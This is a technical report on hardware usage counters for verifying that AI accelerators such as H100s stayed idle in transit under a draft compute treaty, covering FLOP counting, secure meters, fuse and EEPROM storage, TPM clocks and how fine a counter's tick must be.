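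The inspector has to subtract the self-test's share from every reading. For powered time, the inspector only needs to time the self-test with a watch. For FLOP or memory traffic, the inspector has to know exactly what the test does, or ask the technician to run it again and check that the count rises by the same amount.

Counters of powered time and starts reveal both secret sessions, but do not show which one was idle and which did real work. The tensor and FLOP counters register only the session with real work. An inspector would probably want to know about the idle session too, since the chip was running when it should have been in a crate. A chip with one counter of each kind would reveal both sessions and show which involved real work.

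If the technician replaced the self-test with ten minutes of the owner's work, and that work advanced the counters by similar amounts, none of them would show the substitution. This hardly matters, because ten minutes at full speed is 6 × 10^17 FLOP per chip, and a thousand chips doing this would reach only 6% of the treaty's approval threshold.

### Why a FLOP count is ambiguous

How many FLOP a chip has done depends on the counting rules. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications and almost as many additions, so the usual count is two billion FLOP. But a chip normally does each multiplication together with an addition in one step, so a counter that registers steps would show one billion.

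A count of arithmetic also depends on the number format. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but less precisely, and a rule could count an 8-bit operation as a whole FLOP or as half of one. The chip can also multiply 8-bit integers, at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second according to Petrie and Aarne's figures. A counter that included only floating-point operations would show zero for a matrix multiplication done in integers. This is a serious gap, because many finished models run well on 8-bit integers.

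Sparsity causes a similar problem. If half the numbers in one matrix are zeros in a suitable pattern, recent NVIDIA chips can skip them and finish in up to half the time. Manufacturers often include the skipped operations in the advertised speed, which gives two billion again, while a counter of operations performed would show one billion.

Programs also repeat work to save memory. Training produces many intermediate results, which developers often delete and calculate again later. Recalculating all of them raises the total arithmetic in a training run by about a third. The hardware would count this repeated work, but the formula developers generally use to estimate the size of a run leaves it out.

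Counting is also harder when a rule limits the FLOP used to produce a particular model, because the count has to include work on every chip that contributed. Petrie and Aarne sketch a system in which each accelerator sends its running total along with any data it passes to others. An owner could try to evade this by feeding the results of one run into another as ordinary outside data, which Petrie and Aarne call FLOP "laundering". To prevent it, an auditor would have to vouch for data entering the cluster, or the system would have to delay the data long enough to make laundering impractical. More general checks need a record of the operations themselves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 accelerators could add a gigabyte to such a record every second.

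### Why proving zero use is easier

Write the reading of a workload counter as

*C* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

where each *a* is the amount of one kind of activity, such as 16-bit multiplication or memory transfer, and each *w* is how much the counter rises per unit of that activity. To measure the size of a training run, every *w* has to match the definition in the rule. To detect any use at all, every *w* just has to be greater than zero, and the tick small enough to register the smallest job that matters. In that case *C* stays at zero only if every *a* is zero.

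Most disputes about how to count FLOP therefore don't matter for a chip that sat unused in a crate. If the chip did no arithmetic, its count is zero whether an 8-bit operation counts as one or a half, and whether or not repeated work counts. Leaving out integer arithmetic does matter, because it sets one *w* to zero, and the count would then miss any integer work the chip did.

Errors of scale are just as harmless. NVIDIA warns that on one of its Blackwell-generation chips, a measure of how busy a certain arithmetic unit is can read up to twice the true value. That makes the figure a poor basis for a bill or a legal limit, but an idle unit would still read zero. Designers of a counter for non-use can therefore accept a lot of inaccuracy if it helps them cover everything the chip can do. Powered time and elapsed cycles are attractive because they provide that coverage without a list of activities.

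### What O'Gara and colleagues ask of a secure meter

AI chips already contain performance counters, which register events such as arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data movement to help programmers find out why a program is slow. O'Gara and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2024 workshop, propose turning this idea into a "secure meter". It should be able to count five things:

- the volume of data moved to and from memory
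- the volume of data moved off the chip
- arithmetic operations
- total instructions
- use of the tensor units

Ordinary performance counters do not qualify as secure meters because the user can control and reset them. O'Gara and colleagues want a secure meter's values to be outside the user's control, and they want a protected part of the chip to be able to read the values and certify that they came from the right chip. They treat preventing resets and extracting the values without interference as open research problems.

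Another weakness of performance counters as evidence of non-use is that they generally record nothing unless someone has set them up. A chip can count only a limited number of event types at once, so a profiling tool has to select them in advance, and may run the same work several times to collect a long list. On NVIDIA's systems, the machine's administrator controls access to the counters, according to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*. That protects users from one another, but it doesn't constrain the owner, because the administrator works for the owner.

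The five quantities suit the uses O'Gara and colleagues have in mind, such as licensing chips and checking what kind of work they do. The five don't include powered time or clock cycles. Total instructions would be the best evidence of non-use among them, because that count covers general-purpose and integer work as well as tensor operations.

They would allow a reset in some circumstances, such as when the owner renews a licence. This would be dangerous for a chip in transit, because somebody could use the chip, renew the licence to reset the meter, and deliver the chip with a low count. The agreement would have to forbid renewals between readings, or the chip would have to count resets separately.

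### Three designs for a meter

Ansari compares the strengths of three ways to build a FLOP meter into or around a chip, but rates on-chip metering as a whole rather than each design. The rating is "requires R&D", the third of four readiness levels, which means that on-chip metering is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and has an allowance that falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. An outside authority can raise the allowance by issuing a signed licence. Someone who wanted to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Ansari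 considers this redundancy the design's main strength, and the lack of a single protective boundary around the blocks its weakness.

Ansari reports that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors and that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Both figures come from Petrie. The largest part of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which has about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then have 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. This share of transistors equals the share of area only if the blocks are as densely packed as the rest of the chip. The estimate also leaves out the circuits that would carry licences to the blocks. The true figure could easily be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher before chip area became a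 serious objection.

A bigger problem is that Petrie's blocks do not record past use. The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on, whatever the chip did before. To turn the blocks into meters, designers would have to add a total that counts upwards and survives a loss of power, and the estimate for the main design does not include memory for that. (Petrie does describe a variant that permanently stores the number of licences used, which would be a crude usage record.)

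The blocks could still support a claim of non-use in another way. Once the chip has lost power at site A, it cannot compute until it receives new licences. Each licence is tied to a fresh random number, so old ones do not work. The issuing authority could show that it had issued none during the journey. This would prove non-use only if an inspector had seen the chip lose power and nobody had stolen the authority's signing key.

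Petrie also considers a program that uses only the parts of a chip that no block controls, and proposes auditing the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks cover every path for data and computation. An arithmetic counter needs the same audit, because it would miss work done in parts of the chip that it doesn't monitor.

The second design puts one "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering. Petrie and Aarne say it could monitor things such as the chip's instructions, memory, network traffic, performance counters and power. In their most robust version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, so inspectors do not have to trust the chip's own records of its work. Ansari considers a single enclosure easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody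 has established how much this design would slow the chip down.

The third design adapts chips' existing performance counters. Ansari, citing a RAND report, says the H100's counters cover FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on two kinds of link. This design is the cheapest and the least secure against a hostile owner. Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and guarantee processors for international verification.

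That recommendation makes sense for measuring how much AI computing a country has done, but it may be more than inspectors need for a chip in transit. A powered-time counter does not have to inspect instructions or handle the chip's data, so a small circuit could do the counting, although its total would need the same protection as any other counter's.

### The conflict with confidential computing

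Confidential computing is meant to keep a customer's data from the machine's operator. Performance counters weaken that protection because their record of hardware activity can reveal what a program is doing. Nertney, writing for NVIDIA, says this is why the H100 disables them in its full confidential mode, "CC-On". Developers who need the counters can switch to CC-DevTools mode, which keeps the encryption but restores access.

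The same is true of Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. NVIDIA's 2025 white paper on the security of both generations repeats the policy and the reason for it. The evidence for Rubin, the next generation, is indirect. Nsight Compute 2026.4 supports Rubin, but NVIDIA says the tool cannot profile a GPU in any confidential-computing mode. This restriction probably reflects the same policy, but it is a limit of one tool and doesn't prove how Rubin's own counters behave.

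Performance counters can leak information about the data a program is processing. *Shape and Substance* (2026) describes attacks on AI models that process images on a user's own computer. Under common Linux settings, an ordinary program can read the main processor's performance counters while another program runs. The model divides each image into tiles according to the image's proportions, so the amount of work can reveal its shape.

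*PAGE404* (2026) examines NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a GPU with a CPU. The GH200's hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of the main memory, and the driver uses these counts to decide which data to move closer to the GPU. An attacker sharing the machine could exploit this mechanism to identify a language model's architecture and learn something about the prompt it was processing.

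In both attacks, the spy needs to know what happened at a particular moment or in a particular part of memory, whereas an inspector needs only one total from before a journey and one from after it. A FLOP counter that ticks once per 10^15 operations, like the one imagined earlier, could rise by about 864,000 over ten days at full speed, so the difference between the two readings contains at most 20 bits of information. A spy who reads ten 32-bit counters a thousand times a second could collect up to 320,000 bits every second.

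Even a coarse total could reveal something valuable if it covered a period of normal work. FLOP totals added up across a cluster would show roughly how much computing went into a new model, which many companies keep secret. Several totals together would reveal more. Ansari notes, for example, that the proportion of multiply-and-add operations among all instructions helps to distinguish AI from other work. Powered time is much less sensitive. If a chip stayed in its crate, the difference between readings would reveal only that it had done no work.

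A program that read the same FLOP counter continuously could reveal when a job started, paused and finished, because the count would increase about once a second while the chip was busy. The chip should therefore release the total only rarely, for example once per start, before any customer's program runs.

The counter should also keep counting in confidential mode. NVIDIA's documents describe the performance counters as disabled in that mode, but do not make clear whether the counters stop or users lose access to them. If they stop, an owner could hide computation from a counter adapted from them by switching the mode on. A secure meter would have to keep increasing its total in confidential mode while blocking access to detailed readings.

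Current GPUs already release some information in confidential mode. According to NVIDIA, the management channels that stay open provide only anonymous data about the card's health, and hours of operation would arguably fit that description. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 blocks the host computer from most of its control registers in this mode. The H100's signed attestation report covers the chip's identity, firmware and security settings, and a future chip could add a usage total. If even the total were too sensitive, the chip could compare it with the previous reading and sign only a yes or no answer to whether the count has risen by more than the declared self-test allows.

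## How can a count survive power-off without being turned back?

A counter must copy its total into non-volatile memory to keep it through a loss of power. Components costing a few dollars already do this, but preventing someone from putting a lower number back is harder. Memory that can be updated millions of times can usually be set to a lower number as easily as a higher one. Burning a fuse is irreversible, but a chip eventually runs out of fuses. For a chip in transit, the best compromise is probably a coarse count in fuses on the processor itself, with a fuse burned before each stretch of work rather than after it.

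### How a total reaches storage

A typical counter works like this:

1. While the chip runs, each tick adds one to a register in working memory.
2. At set moments, such as once an hour or when the power starts to fail, a small controller copies the register into non-volatile memory.
3. The controller reads the stored value back to check it.
4. At the next start, the controller loads the stored value into the register, and counting resumes from there.

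A sudden power cut loses every tick since the last save. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an adversary can choose when the power fails. If the counter saves once an hour and the owner cuts the power after 59 minutes every time, the stored total never increases.

They suggest three ways to keep a power cut from erasing part of the count. The counter could write to flash memory at every tick, but this is slow and wears the flash out if ticks are frequent. A capacitor, which stores a little electrical energy, could power one last save when the supply fails. Or the counter could add a fixed amount to its total at every start, to cover any counts the last power cut might have erased. For counts that rise quickly, they favour hourly saves plus a capacitor.

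A stricter way to round up is to count time in advance. Suppose the counter works in hours. At each start, it adds one hour to the stored total before it lets the arithmetic units run, and when that hour is over it adds another before it lets them continue. Cutting the power then hides nothing, because the stored total already includes the current hour. This method overcounts. In the example of the H100 that travels from site A to site B, the inspector's five-minute start would add one hour to the count. If somebody had also run the chip for two hours on the way, the count would rise by three hours in total. For proving non-use, overcounting is better than undercounting, because an inspector can subtract a known amount for each declared start but cannot recover time that the counter never stored.

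Power can also fail in the middle of a write. In binary, going from 4,095 to 4,096 changes 13 bits. If only some of them change, the memory could hold any number from 0 to 8,191. The usual remedy is to keep two copies, each with a checksum, and always overwrite the older one. If the new copy is damaged, the device goes back to the previous one. That is fine for a printer's page count, but it would lower a secure meter's total by one step. A secure meter should instead treat a half-finished write as proof that the tick happened and advance the count.

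The memory can also wear out. A counter that has stopped working looks the same as one on a chip that has stayed off, so an undetected failure is much worse here than in most devices. If the controller cannot confirm a write, it should stop the chip from computing, or at least record a permanent error.

### Which memory?

EEPROM and flash store each bit as electric charge behind a thin layer of insulation. Every rewrite pushes charge through that layer and damages it slightly. The main difference is that EEPROM can erase and change a few bytes at a time, while flash has to erase a whole block.

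A fuse is a narrow conducting link that a strong current breaks. An antifuse is a thin insulator that conducts once a high voltage punctures it. Neither change can be undone without equipment that can repair individual structures inside a chip. Ferroelectric memory stores a bit in the electrical polarisation of a crystal, and magnetic memory stores it in the direction of a tiny magnet. Both can be rewritten far more times than flash, though some magnetic memories are designed to hold data for longer, which greatly reduces the number of rewrites they survive. The remaining option is to keep ordinary registers powered by a battery.

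The endurance figures in the table are typical orders of magnitude, and individual products vary widely.

| Memory | Writes before it wears out | Can someone write a lower value? | Size | Available in leading-edge logic processes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEPROM | 50,000 to 1 million | Yes, unless other circuits prevent it | Large cells | No; normally a separate chip or an older process |
| Flash | 10,000 to 100,000 erasures per block | Yes, unless other circuits prevent it | Small cells | Rarely below about 28 nanometres |
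| Fuses and antifuses | One change per bit | No | Fuses large, antifuses small | Yes |
| Ferroelectric memory | 10 billion or more | Yes, unless other circuits prevent it | Medium | No; mostly separate chips |
| Magnetic memory | 100,000 to over a trillion, depending on design | Yes, unless other circuits prevent it | Small cells | In some advanced processes, but behind the leading edge |
| Battery-backed registers | Practically unlimited | Yes, and a dead battery erases everything | Large cells, plus the battery | Registers yes; the battery has to be outside the chip |

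The last column matters because the H100 is made on a 5-nanometre-class process, where embedded flash is not realistic. A counter on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units will therefore probably have to use fuses or antifuses. Rewritable memory will have to go on a separate piece of silicon, which someone might be able to detach.

Fuses are also the only memory in the table whose count cannot be lowered, whatever the surrounding circuits do. A count in any of the others can be lowered by anyone who gains write access to the memory. O'Gara and colleagues want only one component, such as a protected processor, to be able to read and write it. They think the storage that chips already use for their configuration is nearly suitable, though a counter needs more frequent rewriting and stricter security. As one option, they suggest putting standard flash inside a secure enclosure and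 filtering its power supply, so that nobody can cause errors by disturbing the voltage.

Unlike any of the memories, a battery can keep a monitoring circuit running while the accelerator is off, so the circuit could detect interference during the journey. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery inside the enclosure that lasts through restarts, shipping and storage. They also consider layering batteries, so that if someone removes a large outer one, smaller ones inside trigger a response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance. But batteries run down, and a dead one would look like an attack, so a treaty covering hundreds of thousands of chips would produce regular false alarms.

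### The arithmetic for five years

If an accelerator runs continuously for five years, a counter that saves every hour makes 43,800 writes, one that saves every minute about 2.6 million, and one that saves every second about 158 million.

The table applies this to rewritable cells that last 50,000 writes each and to an array that burns one fuse per tick. It assumes that each stored record takes 16 bytes, enough for a total and a checksum, and that each fuse takes up one square micrometre, including its share of the wiring. That area is optimistic for fuses and more reasonable for antifuses.

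| Tick | Writes in five years | Copies of the record needed to spread the wear | Rewritable memory | Area of a one-bit-per-tick array | Share of an H100's 814 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 43,800 | 1 | 16 bytes | 0.04 mm² | 0.005% |
| Minute | 2,628,000 | 53 | about 850 bytes | 2.6 mm² | 0.3% |
| Second | 157,680,000 | 3,154 | about 50 kilobytes | 158 mm² | 19% |

The main problem with keeping the count in rewritable memory is that every record can still be rewritten. Wear is a lesser problem. A single EEPROM cell that changed every second would fail within a day and a half, but the controller can write each new record to a different place in turn, which takes only 50 kilobytes of memory. Even flash that lasts only 10,000 erasures would need about 250 kilobytes.

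The fuse array needs many fuses because it cannot count in ordinary binary. To go from 3 (011) to 4 (100), a binary counter sets one bit and clears two, but a burned fuse cannot be cleared. The array has to keep a tally instead, burning one more fuse for each tick. It could also write each new total in unused cells, but every tick would then use up 32 bits for a 32-bit number, where a tally uses one. Design & Reuse's *Antifuse memory IP fuels low-power designs* recommends something similar for data that seldom change, with software that skips the outdated entries.

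O'Gara and colleagues think tallies of fuses are practical only for rare events whose count stays low, such as licence activations. Hours of use arguably qualify. Even if each fuse took up ten times the assumed area, counting every hour for five years would need less than half a square millimetre. Counting every second over the same period, with fuses of that size, would need almost the area of two H100 chips.

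A chip that stores hours in fuses and the minutes of the current hour in flash can be cheated by anyone able to rewrite the flash. They could run the chip for 59 minutes, set the minutes back to zero and repeat this indefinitely without burning a fuse. The safe rule is to burn a new fuse at every start, however little of the last hour the chip used. Ten starts a day for five years would take another 18,250 fuses, which is still cheap. When the fuse array is full, the chip has to stop working or visibly lose its status as a metered chip.

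### The TPM's clock and counts

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores secret keys and signs statements about the machine. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry standard, specifies timing features close to what an inspector needs. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest.

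The TPM's Clock counts milliseconds while the TPM has power. Software can move it forward but not back, except when the machine gets a new owner. Clock can run in volatile memory, and the standard lets manufacturers save it to nonvolatile memory as rarely as once every 2^22 milliseconds (about 70 minutes) to limit wear. Before an orderly shutdown, the computer notifies the TPM, which saves the exact value. After a sudden power cut, Clock restarts from its last saved value and may repeat more than an hour of readings.

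The standard uses a flag called Safe to mark when Clock may be repeating itself. The TPM clears this flag after a disorderly shutdown and sets it again after the next save. Rounding Clock up after every power cut would prevent the repetition, but it would also push Clock into the future, and nobody could set it back to the right time.

The TPM keeps two counts alongside its clock. resetCount is a 32-bit number in non-volatile memory that rises each time the TPM starts with its previous state lost, as it does after an ordinary power-off. restartCount rises after lesser interruptions, such as sleep, and returns to zero whenever resetCount rises. If someone ran a server for ten one-hour sessions and cut the power after each, Clock might lose all ten hours, but resetCount would rise by ten. The standard describes this way of making time appear to stop, and suggests rules that depend on the number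 of restarts as well as the time.

The TPM includes Clock, both counts and the flag in every attestation it signs, so an inspector would get them together. For privacy, it may add a secret constant to the counts. The constant doesn't change for a given signing key, so the difference between two readings signed with that key remains correct.

Clock is nevertheless a poor hour meter. Under the standard, software is expected to move it forward after each start to make up for the time the TPM had no power. After that correction, Clock shows the same advance for ten days in a crate as for ten days of computing. Anyone with the right authorisation can also change Clock's rate. That adjustment and the permitted error in the TPM's oscillator could together make Clock run as much as 32.5% fast or slow.

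resetCount is more useful, but the owner can lower it. The command that clears the TPM for a new owner sets both Clock and resetCount to zero. If resetCount was 12 at site A, someone could use the server, clear the TPM and restart it until the count reached the expected 13. An inspector can guard against this by requiring a signature from the same key at both sites, because clearing the TPM makes the previous owner's keys unusable.

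The TPM also offers general-purpose 64-bit counters, which come closer to a secure meter. One type counts in working memory and saves its value at an orderly shutdown or whenever it reaches a multiple of a fixed number. After a sudden power cut, the TPM raises the count to the highest value it could have reached without another save. In the standard's example, the fixed number is 4,096 and the stored value is 95,137, so the count resumes at 98,303. The resumed count may be up to 4,095 too high but is never too low. Someone who controls the machine's firmware can create a counter that nobody can delete and that survives a change of owner.

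However, these counters rise only when software increments them, and the owner chooses the software. The TPM's own clock and reset count are limited in a different way, because they apply to the TPM in a particular server, and an accelerator can be moved out of that server.

### A recorder for a few dollars

Manufacturers of industrial equipment often want to know how long a machine has run, for example to decide whether it is still under warranty. Maxim Integrated's *DS1682 Total-Elapsed-Time Recorder with Alarm* (2018) describes a small chip that records this. Analog Devices, which now owns Maxim, lists the chip as still in production in its own *DS1682 Total-Elapsed-Time Recorder with Alarm*, from $3.70 each for orders of a thousand.

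The DS1682 has an input called EVENT, which the manufacturer connects to a signal that is high whenever the equipment runs. The DS1682 records how long the signal stays high, in quarter-seconds, for up to 34 years in total, and counts up to about 131,000 separate events. It ignores pulses shorter than about 35 milliseconds, so electrical noise doesn't register as use. Its oscillator is typically accurate to 2%, which is accurate enough to detect a two-hour session.

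The recorder saves only when an event ends, which reduces wear on its EEPROM. A ten-day run therefore uses only one write. The recorder rotates among three memory banks, each good for 50,000 writes, so the event counter reaches its maximum before the memory wears out.

The disadvantage is that the recorder loses the whole session, however long it was, if that one write fails. The write takes up to 300 milliseconds and often has to happen just as the power disappears. Maxim's suggested circuit has a 30-microfarad capacitor to keep the recorder going, and a diode that stops other components from draining it. The capacitor can supply the maximum writing current of 300 microamps for long enough to finish the write, while its voltage falls from 5.5 to 2.5 volts. An H100 drawing 700 watts would use up that energy in about half a microsecond, so the diode is essential. A secure meter should also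 save periodically, or record usage before it happens.

A newer, related chip writes faster. Maxim Integrated's *DS1683 Total-Elapsed-Time and Event Recorder with Alarm* lists a write time of 10 to 20 milliseconds and four memory banks that together last 200,000 writes.

The DS1682 has a reset command, which is useful after a repair shop fits new parts. But the chip can be reset only once, and the equipment's manufacturer can permanently lock the time and event registers against changes. When a counter reaches its maximum, it stops instead of starting again from zero. This prevents one kind of rollback, but a full counter can't record further use, so an inspector should reject a chip whose counter is full.

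Locking protects the count inside a recorder, but it doesn't prove that the recorder's input is still connected to the equipment. It also doesn't prove which recorder the inspector is reading, because the DS1682 doesn't sign its readings. These gaps matter little in a warranty dispute, but they would matter a great deal if the owner were a state trying to hide a shipment of GPUs.

### Antifuses that expose second-hand chips

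Dealers sometimes take chips out of scrapped electronics and sell them as new. Buyers, much like the inspector, therefore need to know whether a chip has run since it left the factory. *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs* (Zhang and Tehranipoor, 2014) proposed keeping a usage record inside the chip so that buyers could check.

Zhang and Tehranipoor's antifuse sensor combines counters with one-time-programmable memory. It can count cycles of the chip's main clock, which measures running time, or count how often a selected group of wires switches between 0 and 1, which is closer to a measure of work. The counters turn a very fast signal into a slow one that the memory can record. Zhang and Tehranipoor report that the stored usage times accurately identify recycled chips, even after very brief use. Their results from 90-nanometre test chips support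 a separate sensor, which measures ageing.

The designer sets the sensor's resolution by choosing how many cycles pass before the memory records a tick, and finer ticks fill more memory. The University of California's *Innovative Sensors for Detection of Counterfeited ICs*, which advertises a competing design, says antifuse sensors need a large area to provide more accurate usage information. This is consistent with the arithmetic for fuse arrays.

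Detecting recycled chips is also easier than monitoring chips under a treaty. A buyer only needs to distinguish new from used, so the memory can fill up after a few months of use and still show that the chip is used. A treaty counter has to register two more hours on a chip that has already worked legitimately for four years. It therefore needs enough capacity for the chip's whole life at the same fine resolution, and that capacity takes up most of the area.

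### Die, package or board

The compute die is the piece of silicon that holds the arithmetic units, and an inspector wants to know whether it ran. A counter can sit on that die, on a separate chip in the same package, or on the circuit board.

The board is the cheapest place for the counter, because a manufacturer could add a recorder there without redesigning the processor and use whichever memory suits the job. But O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres, so workshops can evidently take such hardware apart and rebuild it in quantity. If an H100 ran on a second board for part of its journey, the first board's counter would not change, however good its memory, because the first board had not been used.

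An unchanged count on the board therefore proves only that the board stayed off. To conclude anything about the compute die, the inspector needs separate evidence that the die stayed on that board. If there is a 10% chance that it did not, there is a 10% chance that the reading is no evidence about the die.

Putting the counter in the same package as the compute die makes the two much harder to separate. An H100's package already holds stacks of memory beside the compute die, on a shared base that connects them. A small counter chip, made in an older process that offers embedded flash, could sit on the same base. Removing it would take specialised equipment and could easily ruin the processor. Still, O'Gara and colleagues include the parts inside a package among those an attacker might take apart and recombine.

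Their suggested defence is component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and won't operate with a part they don't recognise. For a usage counter, the compute die has to be the part that stops working when the check fails. If only the counter checks its partner, someone could remove the die and run it without the counter. The die should also require a response that only its own counter can calculate, because a fake counter could copy a fixed identifier.

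A counter on the compute die doesn't need pairing. It can use the same clock and power as the arithmetic units, and nobody can move it to another chip. This mostly establishes which chip the count belongs to, though the inspector still has to check that the reading came from that chip. However, the counter can only store its count in fuses or antifuses, and it has to be designed into the processor from the beginning. Burning a fuse also takes more voltage or current than ordinary logic does. If that supply comes from the board, an owner might withhold it, so the die should not compute until it has confirmed that the fuse burned.

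The sealed enclosure around a guarantee processor could make a separate counter nearly as convincing. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of that design, which encloses the accelerator's memory too. If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secrets on both chips and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor could keep the count in any kind of memory, and anyone who separated it from the accelerator would be left with a disabled accelerator. This depends on the enclosure detecting the attempt, so evading the count would be no harder than opening the enclosure undetected. Petrie and colleagues were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 per unit, mostly the cost of the AI processor, but did not intend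 it to meet all of their security requirements.

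## How fine must a counter be?

An unchanged count proves non-use only if the chip could not have done a useful amount of computing without changing it. How often the counter must tick depends mostly on how it handles a session that ends between ticks. If it adds a full tick before the chip starts work, it can tick once an hour, or even once a day, and an unchanged reading still means the chip did nothing. But a counter that discards partial ticks can miss days of computing split into short sessions, unless something else counts the starts.

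### How much work a reading can hide

Suppose *N* chips travel together, and each can do at most *R* FLOP/s. Each has a running-time counter that ticks every *τ* seconds. A session is one stretch of running, from power-on to power-off. Let *C* be the total rise in the chips' counters between the two readings, and *W* the total work the chips did.

If the counters round every session up to a whole number of ticks, no chip can run for longer than its ticks show. Therefore

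*W* ≤ *R* × *τ* × *C*

If no counter rose, *C* is zero and so is *W*, whatever the size of the tick.

If the counters discard partial ticks, each session can hide almost one tick of running. With *S* sessions across all the chips,

*W* ≤ *R* × *τ* × (*C* + *S*)

An inspector who doesn't know *S* cannot use this formula. The owner could stop each chip just before its next tick and restart it, as often as time allows. The only remaining limit is *N* × *R* × *D*, where *D* is the length of the interval in seconds, and the inspector can calculate that limit without reading any counter.

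A third design saves the partial tick when the chip stops. If a chip stops 59 minutes into an hourly tick, the counter resumes from 59 minutes at the next start. Just under one tick of use per chip can then go undetected between two readings, however often the chip starts. But anyone who can reset the saved value can make the counter discard partial ticks.

For example, suppose a chip with an hourly counter runs for 119 minutes and later for 59 minutes, almost three hours in total. The counter records three ticks if it rounds each session up, one if it discards the remainder of each session, and two if it carries the remainder into the next session. An inspector can work out from any of these counts that the chip ran for three hours at most, but if the counter discards remainders, the inspector also needs to know that there were two sessions.

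In these formulas, *τ* is the running time that a power cut can erase, which may be longer than the smallest step on the display. NVIDIA's black box shows seconds, but if it saves its total once a minute, *τ* is a minute. A slowed oscillator also lengthens the tick. Neither problem weakens the evidence from an unchanged reading if the counter stores its first tick in advance, because it stores that tick before the chip does any work.

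### From chip-hours to treaty thresholds

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. This implies about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the value of *R* used below. It is a plausible training speed, not the chip's limit, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak rate (50% utilisation). They call these parameters "realistic but optimistic".

Baker and colleagues note that training runs already commonly reach about 50%. They want a verifier to assume a high figure, so that an unusually efficient owner cannot run more operations than the verifier has allowed for. An inspector who wanted a strict upper limit would set *R* at the peak, about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which would double every amount of work given below and halve every time.

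In a working data centre, a high estimate of *R* may leave an honest operator with less efficient software unable to account for all the operations that the verifier thinks the chips did. This problem does not arise for chips that never ran, since any value of *R* multiplied by zero ticks is zero.

For low-precision arithmetic, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Every 8-bit operation therefore counts as a whole FLOP.

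A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 chip-hours to reach the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP, about 28,000 to reach the cap of 10^23 on further training of older models, and about 280,000 to reach the ban at 10^24. The table shows how quickly groups of chips could reach these limits.

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
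|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 Rubin GPUs | 1.9 minutes | 19 minutes | 3.2 hours |

The last row is for a current accelerator, NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA lists at 1.75 × 10^16 8-bit operations a second for training. At 50% utilisation, that is almost nine times the H100's rate. Rubin's listed 4-bit rate is twice its 8-bit rate, and the treaty counts 4-bit and 8-bit operations equally, so a run in 4-bit numbers could halve the times in that row.

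An hourly tick therefore covers about nine times as much work on a Rubin GPU as on an H100. A standard written in seconds would need revision with each new generation of chips. A workload counter avoids this problem, because a tick of 10^15 FLOP is the same amount of work on any chip. In the formulas above, that amount replaces *R* × *τ*.

All these times rest on the conservative assumption, which Shavit also makes, that training divides perfectly among the chips. Real clusters lose time exchanging data, and nobody could load a large model onto 100,000 chips and train it in 100 seconds. But developers routinely save a half-trained model and resume later, on the same chips or on others, so an owner could carry out a forbidden training run in many short sessions.

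### Ten thousand H100s in transit for five days

Now suppose 10,000 H100s leave one facility and arrive at another five days later. Five days is 432,000 seconds, so the chips could have done at most 10,000 × 10^15 × 432,000 = 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is over four times the level at which the draft treaty bans training.

The table shows how much work could still be hidden if the counters also discard partial ticks and have not risen since the first reading.

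| Tick | Most work hidden by one start per chip | Starts per chip needed to hide 10^22 FLOP | Starts per chip needed to hide 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10^19 FLOP | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 minute | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 17 | about 1,700 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1 | 28 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 | 2 |

With an hourly tick, the chips can exceed the approval threshold in a single unrecorded session, and the owner can run many. A hundred sessions of 59 minutes each would hide about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 82% of what the chips could have done in the five days, and would leave 13 minutes for each restart. Every counter would still show the same number as before the journey.

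The same trick would not work against a one-second tick. Hiding 10^24 FLOP would take 100,000 starts per chip, or one every four seconds, while a GPU server normally needs minutes to start and longer to load a half-trained model. Even a counter that discards remainders leaves little to exploit if its tick is shorter than the time a chip needs to begin useful work. This holds only if the counter starts at power-on. If it started once the software was ready, start-up time would not count toward the tick.

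A one-minute tick would probably be short enough for ordinary servers. It would be less reliable against a state whose engineers had worked on faster start-up, for example by keeping the host computer running and cutting power only to the GPU.

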